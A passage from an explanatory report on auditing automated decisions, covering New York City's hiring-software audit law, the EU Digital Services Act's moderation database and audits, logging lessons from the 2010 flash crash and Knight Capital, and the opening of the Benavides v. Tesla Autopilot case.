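- If all 500 are women and all advance, the women's rate is 800 ÷ 1,500, or 53 percent. Dividing by the men's 40 percent gives 1.33, which means that women did better than men.

The published ratio would be 0.75 in both cases. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits, they found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Such extreme cases are unlikely, and the share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that applicants with unknown demographics had the same demographic mix as the rest. That share is still far too high for a reader to rely on a published ratio of 0.85.

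An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because a few decisions could change it greatly. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20 percent of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, but the employer must explain why, according to ADP TotalSource (2026). Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16 percent of reports. Some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so those scores did not measure how the real software treats applicants.

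### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students act as job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit reports and for notices that tell applicants about the software. Across 391 employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

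These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. A company without a report might not use such software, consider itself exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

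In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on sale, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is only interview evidence, but the auditors had seen results that the public could not. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though they couldn't establish why.

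Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Since Wright and colleagues wrote, the legal risk has shifted toward state law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent. That December, New York State expressly wrote such claims into its own human rights law. A published ratio of 0.6 is therefore less likely to lead to federal enforcement than it was in 2023, but an applicant could still use it in a claim under state law.

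In the larger collection of audits, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. In the earlier sample, about 2 percent of ratios were that low. Much of the contrast comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had the same chance of falling below 0.8 as those in the earlier sample, roughly four audits in ten would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger study involved race or combinations of race and sex, so an employer that reported only a comparison of men and women would have missed them all.

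### The state's check on the city

DCWP initially enforced the law by responding to complaints. In testimony on a City Council bill, it described its approach as "education-first" and said that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what software the employer used or how much weight it had.

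In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias audits, reports that most of the state auditors' test calls to 311, the city's helpline, never reached DCWP.

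The state auditors also re-examined companies that the city had already reviewed. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while DCWP had found one. Thrift also reports 32 companies and one violation. Both sources are commercial guides for employers, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

If all 17 instances were real violations, DCWP's detection rate was about 6 percent. The true rate could be higher if some of the 17 were lawful, or lower if the state auditors also missed violations. Either way, the two public bodies reached very different results on the same companies. The comparison covers whether employers followed the law, not whether their published impact ratios were correct.

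DCWP committed to adopting most of the recommendations, according to DCI. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a Research and Analytics Division, announced in September 2026, with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help DCWP build cases. On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies warned that companies can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

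It is uncertain whether these changes will extend to hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. DCWP's biggest settlement of 2026, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The settlement will let workers send records of their trips directly to the city, an idea that would also help with hiring audits. If job applicants could report their applications and rejections in the same way, the city could compare an employer's totals with records that the employer doesn't control.

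### Whether the law was worth passing

One argument for the law is that auditing of hiring tools barely existed before it. *Null Compliance* credits the law with creating a market for auditors and giving the public more information about these tools. Practitioners have written detailed criteria for the audits in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report that the audit firm Eticas has built software to automate the work, but they list data reliability among the remaining problems. The published figures, though flawed, also allowed researchers to discover the missing data and random scores. Outsiders would probably have seen almost none of this if the law had not required publication.

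Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law has also led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement. This protects applicants from any bias in the software, but they could still face bias from recruiters, whose decisions no law requires anyone to audit.

The most damaging criticism of the law is that employers decide whether it covers them. Better statistics can't fix this, because an employer that considers itself exempt never hires an auditor. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), before using a covered tool, and that DCWP post all audits in one place. This would make reports easier to find and harder to remove quietly, but an employer could still claim that its tool wasn't covered. If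 New York made every employer that scores applicants with software document and register any exemption it claims, as the EU's AI Act requires of providers, DCWP would at least have a list of claimed exemptions to check.

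## Auditing billions of content decisions under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including social networks, marketplaces and app stores. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act doesn't class the software that removes posts and listings on these platforms as high-risk. The DSA is still a good test of log-based auditing because, unlike the AI Act and New York's hiring law, it combines a yearly audit by an outside firm with a public log of individual decisions, many of them fully automated.

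In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit to the list of services under the strictest rules, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

### What the Transparency Database records

When a platform removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database. The Commission opened the database to the public in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls it revolutionary, because earlier transparency reports gave only totals covering six months or more.

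In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

Many of these decisions have nothing to do with speech. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) that Google Shopping submitted 67.8 percent of all statements in the first 100 days. Its product delistings number in the hundreds of millions a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a private project that republishes the figures. The 43 percent therefore depends heavily on how a few marketplaces fill in one field.

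Suppose software removes a photo of a marble statue because it mistakes the statue for pornography. The platform's statement of reasons would give the type of content and the dates of the post and the removal. It would also record that the photo broke the platform's terms and that software both found it and decided to remove it. It wouldn't contain the photo, so an auditor with only the public record could count the removal but couldn't tell that it was a mistake. The auditor couldn't re-run the decision either, because the two automation fields don't identify the software or give its score. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers researchers who want the content to a separate data access procedure. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that this procedure hasn't proved reliable.

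The database also has no entries for content that a platform leaves up. If a platform removes one threat in ten, only that one appears. Platforms must separately publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that a plain accuracy figure can hide missed violations. If two posts in every 1,000 contain hate speech, software that removes nothing is still 99.8 percent accurate, because it is right about the other 998. Wei and colleagues recommend measuring precision, the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, and recall, which auditors would call the detection rate.

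Anyone can download the database as daily files, each with a checksum, a short code used to confirm that the file arrived intact. Like the chained log entries described earlier, a checksum can't reveal statements that were false or missing from the start. The daily files stay online for 18 months, long enough for a yearly audit, before the Commission moves them to an internal archive.

### Checking the log against the platforms' own reports

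Researchers without access to the content can still look for contradictions between the database and the totals that the largest platforms publish in twice-yearly transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for 353.12 million statements that eight social networks submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
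|---|---|---|
| X | No automation in any of 466,400 statements | Automated means for 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removed content taken down automatically |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98% of removed content taken down automatically |

These discrepancies probably have different causes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, marked nearly all its decisions as partially automated, perhaps because its staff check the software's accuracy in general. The researchers thought at least some of these decisions should have counted as fully automated, because no human took part in the removal. TikTok's report covered only September 2023, so the two periods barely overlapped. Still, a gap of 50 percentage points seems too large for the dates alone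 to explain.

X's figures are much harder to explain. The company reported about 2.05 million actions in 54 days but submitted fewer than half a million statements in 100 days. It labelled 99.8 percent of the affected content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared, which is implausible if humans made all of them.

Some oddities were visible in the database alone. On 5 October 2023, YouTube's count jumped to 732,400 decisions from a typical 112,800 a day. Nearly all disabled advertisements, supposedly without any automation. Snapchat recorded a few hundred notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that authorities appoint under the DSA to report illegal content, before any authority had appointed one. This looks like an honest mistake, since Snapchat already ran its own programme under that name.

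If two figures contradict each other, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because the platform supplies both and can make the same mistake twice.

The Commission tried to make the comparison easier by requiring standard templates for transparency reports from July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first of these reports with 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Google reported 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, a country with 18 million residents. Even after the researchers added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million tourists to the population,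 Google's figure was 65 percent higher than the total. Google said it was difficult to recognise one person on several devices, although its figure was for signed-in users. The Commission and the platforms were still discussing inconsistencies between the reports and the statements on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

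Some of the trouble comes from the database's design, which makes platforms choose one of 17 categories for each decision. Three of these are catch-alls. Ranucci and colleagues point out that one, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories such as nudity and age restrictions that overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a platform's rules also fits this category by definition, and the category was the most reported violation in September 2026. If one platform reports twice as many scams as another, it may have more scams or may just label them more precisely.

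The same researchers had a language model sort 31 services' policies into the 17 categories, and the model often assigned several categories to one passage. This is weaker evidence that the categories overlap, because a human reader agreed with only about 30 percent of the model's labels.

### Who audits the platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an outside audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The company chooses the auditor and must give it access to relevant data and premises. The auditor could therefore ask to see the photo of the statue, which researchers using the public database can't do.

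The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules reduce the incentive to be lenient but don't stop a company from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) reserves the term "third-party audit" for audits by examiners who have no contract with the company. Audits that the platform commissions and pays for are second-party under this definition but third-party under ISO's.

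The auditor must judge compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes. In auditing, this means high but not absolute confidence. A draft of the Commission's audit rules, which Hartmann and colleagues discuss, divides the risk of a wrong opinion into three parts:

- inherent risk, the chance that the company would break the rule if it had no controls;
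- control risk, the chance that the company's own controls would miss the breach;
- detection risk, the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it too.

Financial auditors traditionally multiply these risks. Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk at 50 percent and the control risk at 40 percent, and accepts a 5 percent chance of approving a company that broke the rule. Her tests can then miss up to a quarter of breaches, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. But the first two numbers are her own judgements. If the company's controls actually miss 80 percent of breaches, the chance of a wrong approval doubles to 10 percent, while she still calculates it as 5 percent.

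Under Article 37(4), which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces, an audit opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt a plan for carrying them out or to justify not doing so.

### What the auditors concluded

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. For these duties, auditors mostly checked whether the company had documented a process, and most of their opinions were positive or positive with comments.

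Auditors were tougher on Article 16(5), a more specific duty that requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a report of illegal content and how to contest the decision. In the 2024/2025 round, 43 percent of audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty and 19 percent a positive one with comments, according to KPMG, itself one of the auditors. The platforms paid for these audits too, so auditors were probably lenient on the systemic-risk duties in part because those duties are vague.

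Many auditors decline to give an opinion on duties that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received such disclaimers on systemic risk. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach because the Commission may hold relevant evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Missing evidence is a good reason to call an opinion provisional but a weaker reason to withhold one, and at least one auditor reached conclusions anyway.

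That auditor was FTI Consulting, which examined X in the first round while the Commission was investigating the company. FTI gave negative opinions on parts of X's risk assessment and its measures to reduce risk. For example, X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but didn't produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so its audit neither contradicted FTI's findings on them nor checked whether they were right.

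The latest reports, most of which came out in late 2026, show the same split. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe several of them:

| Platform | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | KPMG | No assessment of measures on child protection, transparency and reporting tools, because of investigations |
| Shein | Deloitte | Seven potential risks excluded because of investigations |
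| Pornhub | FTI | Non-compliant on protecting minors, for the second year running |
| AliExpress | FTI | Measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products not shown to be effective enough |

AliExpress rated its own fraud risk "very low". Changing auditors doesn't always help a company. KPMG, for example, declined to give an opinion on AliExpress's systemic-risk duties in 2024, and the new auditor, FTI, criticised AliExpress in 2026.

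### How many decisions an auditor would have to read

Albert reports that researchers found it hard to tell from the first audit reports which methods and evidence the auditors had used. Some errors are also rare, which limits what auditors can conclude from a sample, whatever methods they use.

Suppose an auditor with full access draws 3,000 decisions at random, compares each with the original content, and finds no errors. If the platform's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. In general, after *n* random records without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

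Her clean sample is therefore compatible with one error in every 1,000 decisions, which would be 3.8 million errors among the 3.8 billion decisions in the database.

If one decision in 100,000 is wrong, an auditor must check about 300,000 decisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. At two minutes each, this takes 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. If she recognises only four in five of the errors she sees, she must check 375,000 decisions.

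The size of the log hardly affects how many records the auditor must check. She needs 300,000 whether the platform made 100 million decisions or 3.8 billion. But she needs a separate sample for each conclusion she wants to draw. To give the same assurance for each of the EU's 27 member states, she would have to check 8.1 million records, which would take 270,000 hours. To draw a conclusion for each language, she would also need to know the language of each post. That field is optional in the database, and none of the eight social networks that Trujillo and colleagues first studied had filled it in.

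### Screening the whole log with software

Software can check every decision instead of a sample, but when errors are rare, most of its flags will be false. Suppose a log contains 100 million decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Software that detects 90 percent of wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 1 percent of correct ones would flag about 900 wrong decisions and 1 million correct ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
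|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,990 | 1,000,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,999,010 | 98,999,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Reading them all at two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, which is a hundredth of the time needed to read the whole log but more than three times as long as checking the random sample of 300,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

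A second program could check what the first one flagged. With the same rates, it would keep 810 of the real errors and about 10,000 of the false alarms. An auditor could read these in 360 hours, and about one in 13 would be a real error. This assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes, but AI reviewers often make the same ones.

### Choosing records by risk

The auditor needs to check only about 3,300 of the flagged decisions, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a real error, because errors are about 90 times as common among them as in the log as a whole. This takes about 110 hours instead of 10,000. Concentrating on records where errors seem most likely, known as risk-based sampling, is a much faster way to show that a problem exists and to find examples that the platform can fix.

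But she can't draw direct conclusions about the rest of the log from the flagged decisions. Their error rate isn't the platform's error rate, and finding no errors among them wouldn't show that the other 99 million decisions were sound. If the software can't recognise some kind of mistake, such as wrongly removed posts in a dialect it handles badly, she may never see an example. A platform that learns how she chooses records can also improve only the decisions she is likely to check.

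The auditor can recover some of this by sampling both groups. In stratified sampling, she divides the records into groups by apparent risk, checks a larger share of the risky ones, and then weights the results by the size of each group. Wei and colleagues showed in simulations that this can greatly reduce the cost of estimating how much rule-breaking content a platform misses. To estimate missed content this way, the auditor must sample from everything on the platform, including posts that the Transparency Database leaves out.

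Stratified sampling is less helpful when errors are extremely rare. Suppose the auditor also checks 3,000 unflagged decisions and finds no errors. The upper bound for that group is again one in 1,000, which allows for about 99,000 errors among 99 million decisions. The log in this example contains 1,000 errors, but even if she had found all 900 flagged ones, she could say only that the total is probably between 900 and about 100,000.

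User complaints are another way to find likely errors. Users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to Commission figures in InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026). Independent dispute bodies considered more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they completed.

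These percentages can't be error rates for moderation as a whole, since people mostly contest decisions that seem wrong to them. Platforms reported more than nine billion decisions in the first half of 2025, so users contested only a small fraction. An auditor who read only contested cases would miss people who never noticed that a platform had hidden their posts, or who noticed but didn't complain.

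## Reconstructing automated trading after the 2010 crash and the Knight Capital failure

Like moderation software, trading software makes more decisions than anyone can read, and it makes them faster than anyone can follow. Financial regulators have the longest experience of logging such decisions and reviewing them afterwards. The programs in the two cases below followed rules that programmers wrote, whereas many newer AI systems learn their behaviour from data.

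### Five months to explain a few minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that almost $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. Two US regulators investigated together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now). They published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

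The investigators concentrated on the hour from 2 pm to 3 pm, when about 250 firms traded E-Minis, futures on the S&P 500 share index. One of them, trading between 2:32 and 2:51, only sold. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* names the seller as Waddell & Reed, which wanted to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in its shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* says the firm's algorithm set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

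An algorithm that ties its sales to trading volume can make a fall worse. Suppose it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 9,000 in the next. If frightened traders then start passing contracts rapidly among themselves and volume doubles, it sells 18,000, even though nobody new wants to buy. One lesson in the CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), was that high volume doesn't reliably mean that a market can absorb large sales.

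The investigation took so long partly because no single log covered all the trading. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources that regulators then had to combine. Brokers supplied data on completed trades when asked, but this data left out orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Stocks and options had separate audit trails, and exchanges had their own data feeds. Investigators had to convert all this into one format and find fields that the records shared, which the SEC calls slow and prone to error. Staff also interviewed traders, according to ThinkAdvisor (2010). Even a perfect log of orders would have shown only that Waddell & Reed was selling, so investigators had to learn its reasons from other sources.

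These investigators were independent, since no trading firm chose or paid them, but their report still left questions open. Financial Planning complained that it did little to clarify whether anyone had broken the law. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with contributing to the crash through "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead others, with the intention of cancelling them. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The 2010 report hadn't identified him, though people still dispute how much his orders mattered.

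### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 began in its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the cause back nine years:

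- In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted completed shares and told Power Peg when to stop. They didn't retest Power Peg.
- In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
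- On 1 August, from about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

After the opening, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with the old code and kept sending new orders long after it had filled them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

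In about 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost more than $460 million.

The SEC published its order more than 14 months after Knight's trading failure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, risk controls and incident response plans. Knight chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could reject the choice. The consultant had to give the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. These conditions address a weakness in New York's hiring audits, where some employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

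### One record for every order

Twenty days after the 2010 crash, the SEC proposed a rule requiring a single log of US stock and options trading, according to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The exchanges reported that this log, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), was not fully in place until July 2024.

When an investor orders 1,000 shares, the broker reports receiving the order and sending it to an exchange. The exchange reports that the order arrived and what happened to it next. The CAT's operator matches the identifiers in these reports and gives the sequence one number, so an investigator can follow the order from start to finish. Because the broker and the exchange both report the handover, an exchange's report of an arrival with no matching broker report reveals a gap in the log. The hiring and moderation records described earlier have no such check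 for missing entries.

The CAT still lacks some of the data needed to study a crash like the one in 2010. It covers stocks and listed options but not futures, so it wouldn't contain the E-Mini sale.

The Consolidated Audit Trail is also expensive. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million and process about 14.6 trillion records a year. It took in 154 trillion records in 2024, and its 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. Cost-cutting reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

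Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's formula for dividing the costs but left the CAT in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026, the SEC approved a new formula that bars the CAT from billing brokers after 31 March 2028. Opponents challenged that formula too, and a separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

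The other dispute is about privacy. In January 2026, the SEC approved changes that let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth from the CAT. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name. This is close to the split log suggested earlier for hiring software, so such a log can probably work on a very large scale.

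In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking control of the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that own it, and funding it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The industry would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, and National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* predicts that the exchanges will pass those fees on. But the exchanges would no longer run the log that regulators use to supervise them.

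### Which event came first

An investigator who wants to know whether one firm's sale prompted another's has to compare timestamps from two clocks. The SEC's proposal would require most firms' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official US time. Clocks used only for manual orders or for reports on how firms divided up trades would be allowed to be up to a second off. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep records of the checks for at least three years.

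Suppose Firm A records a sale at 40 milliseconds past 2:32 pm and Firm B records one at 120 milliseconds past. A seems to have sold first, by 80 milliseconds. But if A's clock was 50 milliseconds slow and B's was 50 milliseconds fast, the true times were 90 and 70 milliseconds past, and B sold first. When each clock can be off by 50 milliseconds in either direction, timestamps less than 100 milliseconds apart can't show which sale came first. A program that makes a decision every 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) makes 10,000 decisions in 100 milliseconds.

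The EU is stricter with high-frequency traders. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, requires their clocks to stay within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time.

| Largest error of each clock | Timestamps that can't settle the order | Decisions in that gap, at one every 10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | Less than 100 milliseconds apart | 10,000 |
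| 100 microseconds | Less than 200 microseconds apart | 20 |

Investigators can sometimes work out the order of events even when the clocks disagree. If two orders went to the same exchange, its clock shows which arrived first. An order also can't reach an exchange before the broker sends it, so the CAT's linked records establish part of the sequence. Neither method helps when two firms act separately in different places, and an investigator may then be unable to rule out that the supposed cause came after the supposed effect.

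### Limits that act before the order

The SEC reconstructed Knight's failure in enough detail to identify the server, the untested change and the missing check, but doing so couldn't recover the money. The Consolidated Audit Trail wouldn't have prevented the loss, because firms have until 8 am on the next trading day to report their orders.

In November 2010, six months after the crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The rule applied to Knight in 2012, but the firm's limits weren't connected to its router. One account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no system enforced it automatically. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, didn't display the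 limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

A suitable control could have been simple. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, a check at the router's exit should refuse the next purchase. The check needs a running total but no human judgement, so it can work as fast as the router.

Knight's own reviews had missed the problem. In 2011, its compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm satisfied the new rule, but they didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether others could also send bad orders.

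An outside auditor could have helped before the failure by starting from possible accidents instead of the firm's list of controls. She could have sent duplicate orders through a test copy of the router to see whether anything stopped them. Such a test can reveal a missing control even if the log is incomplete.

Limits have weaknesses too. Knight had a cap on order prices, but it didn't apply to orders received before the opening, which included the 212 that caused the loss. A limit also stops only the kind of harm its designer anticipated. Waddell & Reed meant to sell 75,000 contracts, so a check for duplicate orders would have let the sale through, and only a limit on price or speed could have slowed it.

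### How far this carries over to AI

An order to buy shares has a few standard fields, such as the stock, the quantity and the price. This makes it possible to combine reports from thousands of firms and to express limits as simple arithmetic. Credit and hiring software is fairly similar. A lender could log every score and threshold in fixed fields, and make the software pause if it suddenly refused twice as many applicants as usual.

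AI agents are much harder to control in this way because their actions have no common format. An agent might send an email, change a file or search a website. An operator can limit how much it spends, how many messages it sends and which sites it visits, but a running total can't show whether an email reveals a trade secret. A second AI model could read each email before the agent sends it, but that model would sometimes be wrong, and the checks would slow the agent down.

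Precise clocks matter less for most AI agents, since a language model usually takes seconds over each step and an error of 50 milliseconds would rarely change the apparent order of events. Some agents' transcripts have no timestamps at all, which is a more basic problem. Causes are also harder to find than they were at Knight, where investigators could explain Power Peg's behaviour from its code. A learned model may contain no single instruction that explains a bad decision.

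The CAT's method of collecting two reports of the same event could work for agents that use other companies' services. If an agent places an order with a supplier, the supplier's records can confirm the agent's transcript or reveal an order missing from it. This wouldn't help with a hiring score that never leaves the employer's computers.

The CAT also depends on a regulator that can make every broker and exchange report in the same format. The EU's AI Act sets no such format for most high-risk systems. Regulators could start by standardising the fields most AI systems share, such as the time, model version and action taken, and leave the content of each action in its original form. The logs would then be easier to search and compare, but an auditor would still have to read the content to judge whether an action was proper.

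## The missing Autopilot data in Benavides v. Tesla

When a US broker passes an order to an exchange, both report the handover, so a missing report can be detected. A car manufacturer usually has no counterpart that reports the same data. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the most detailed record of what the car had detected. The record was on Tesla's servers all along, but the lawyers could prove this only after their expert found another copy in the wrecked car's computer.

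### The crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

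The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car gave no warning about them and didn't brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert, without recording why.

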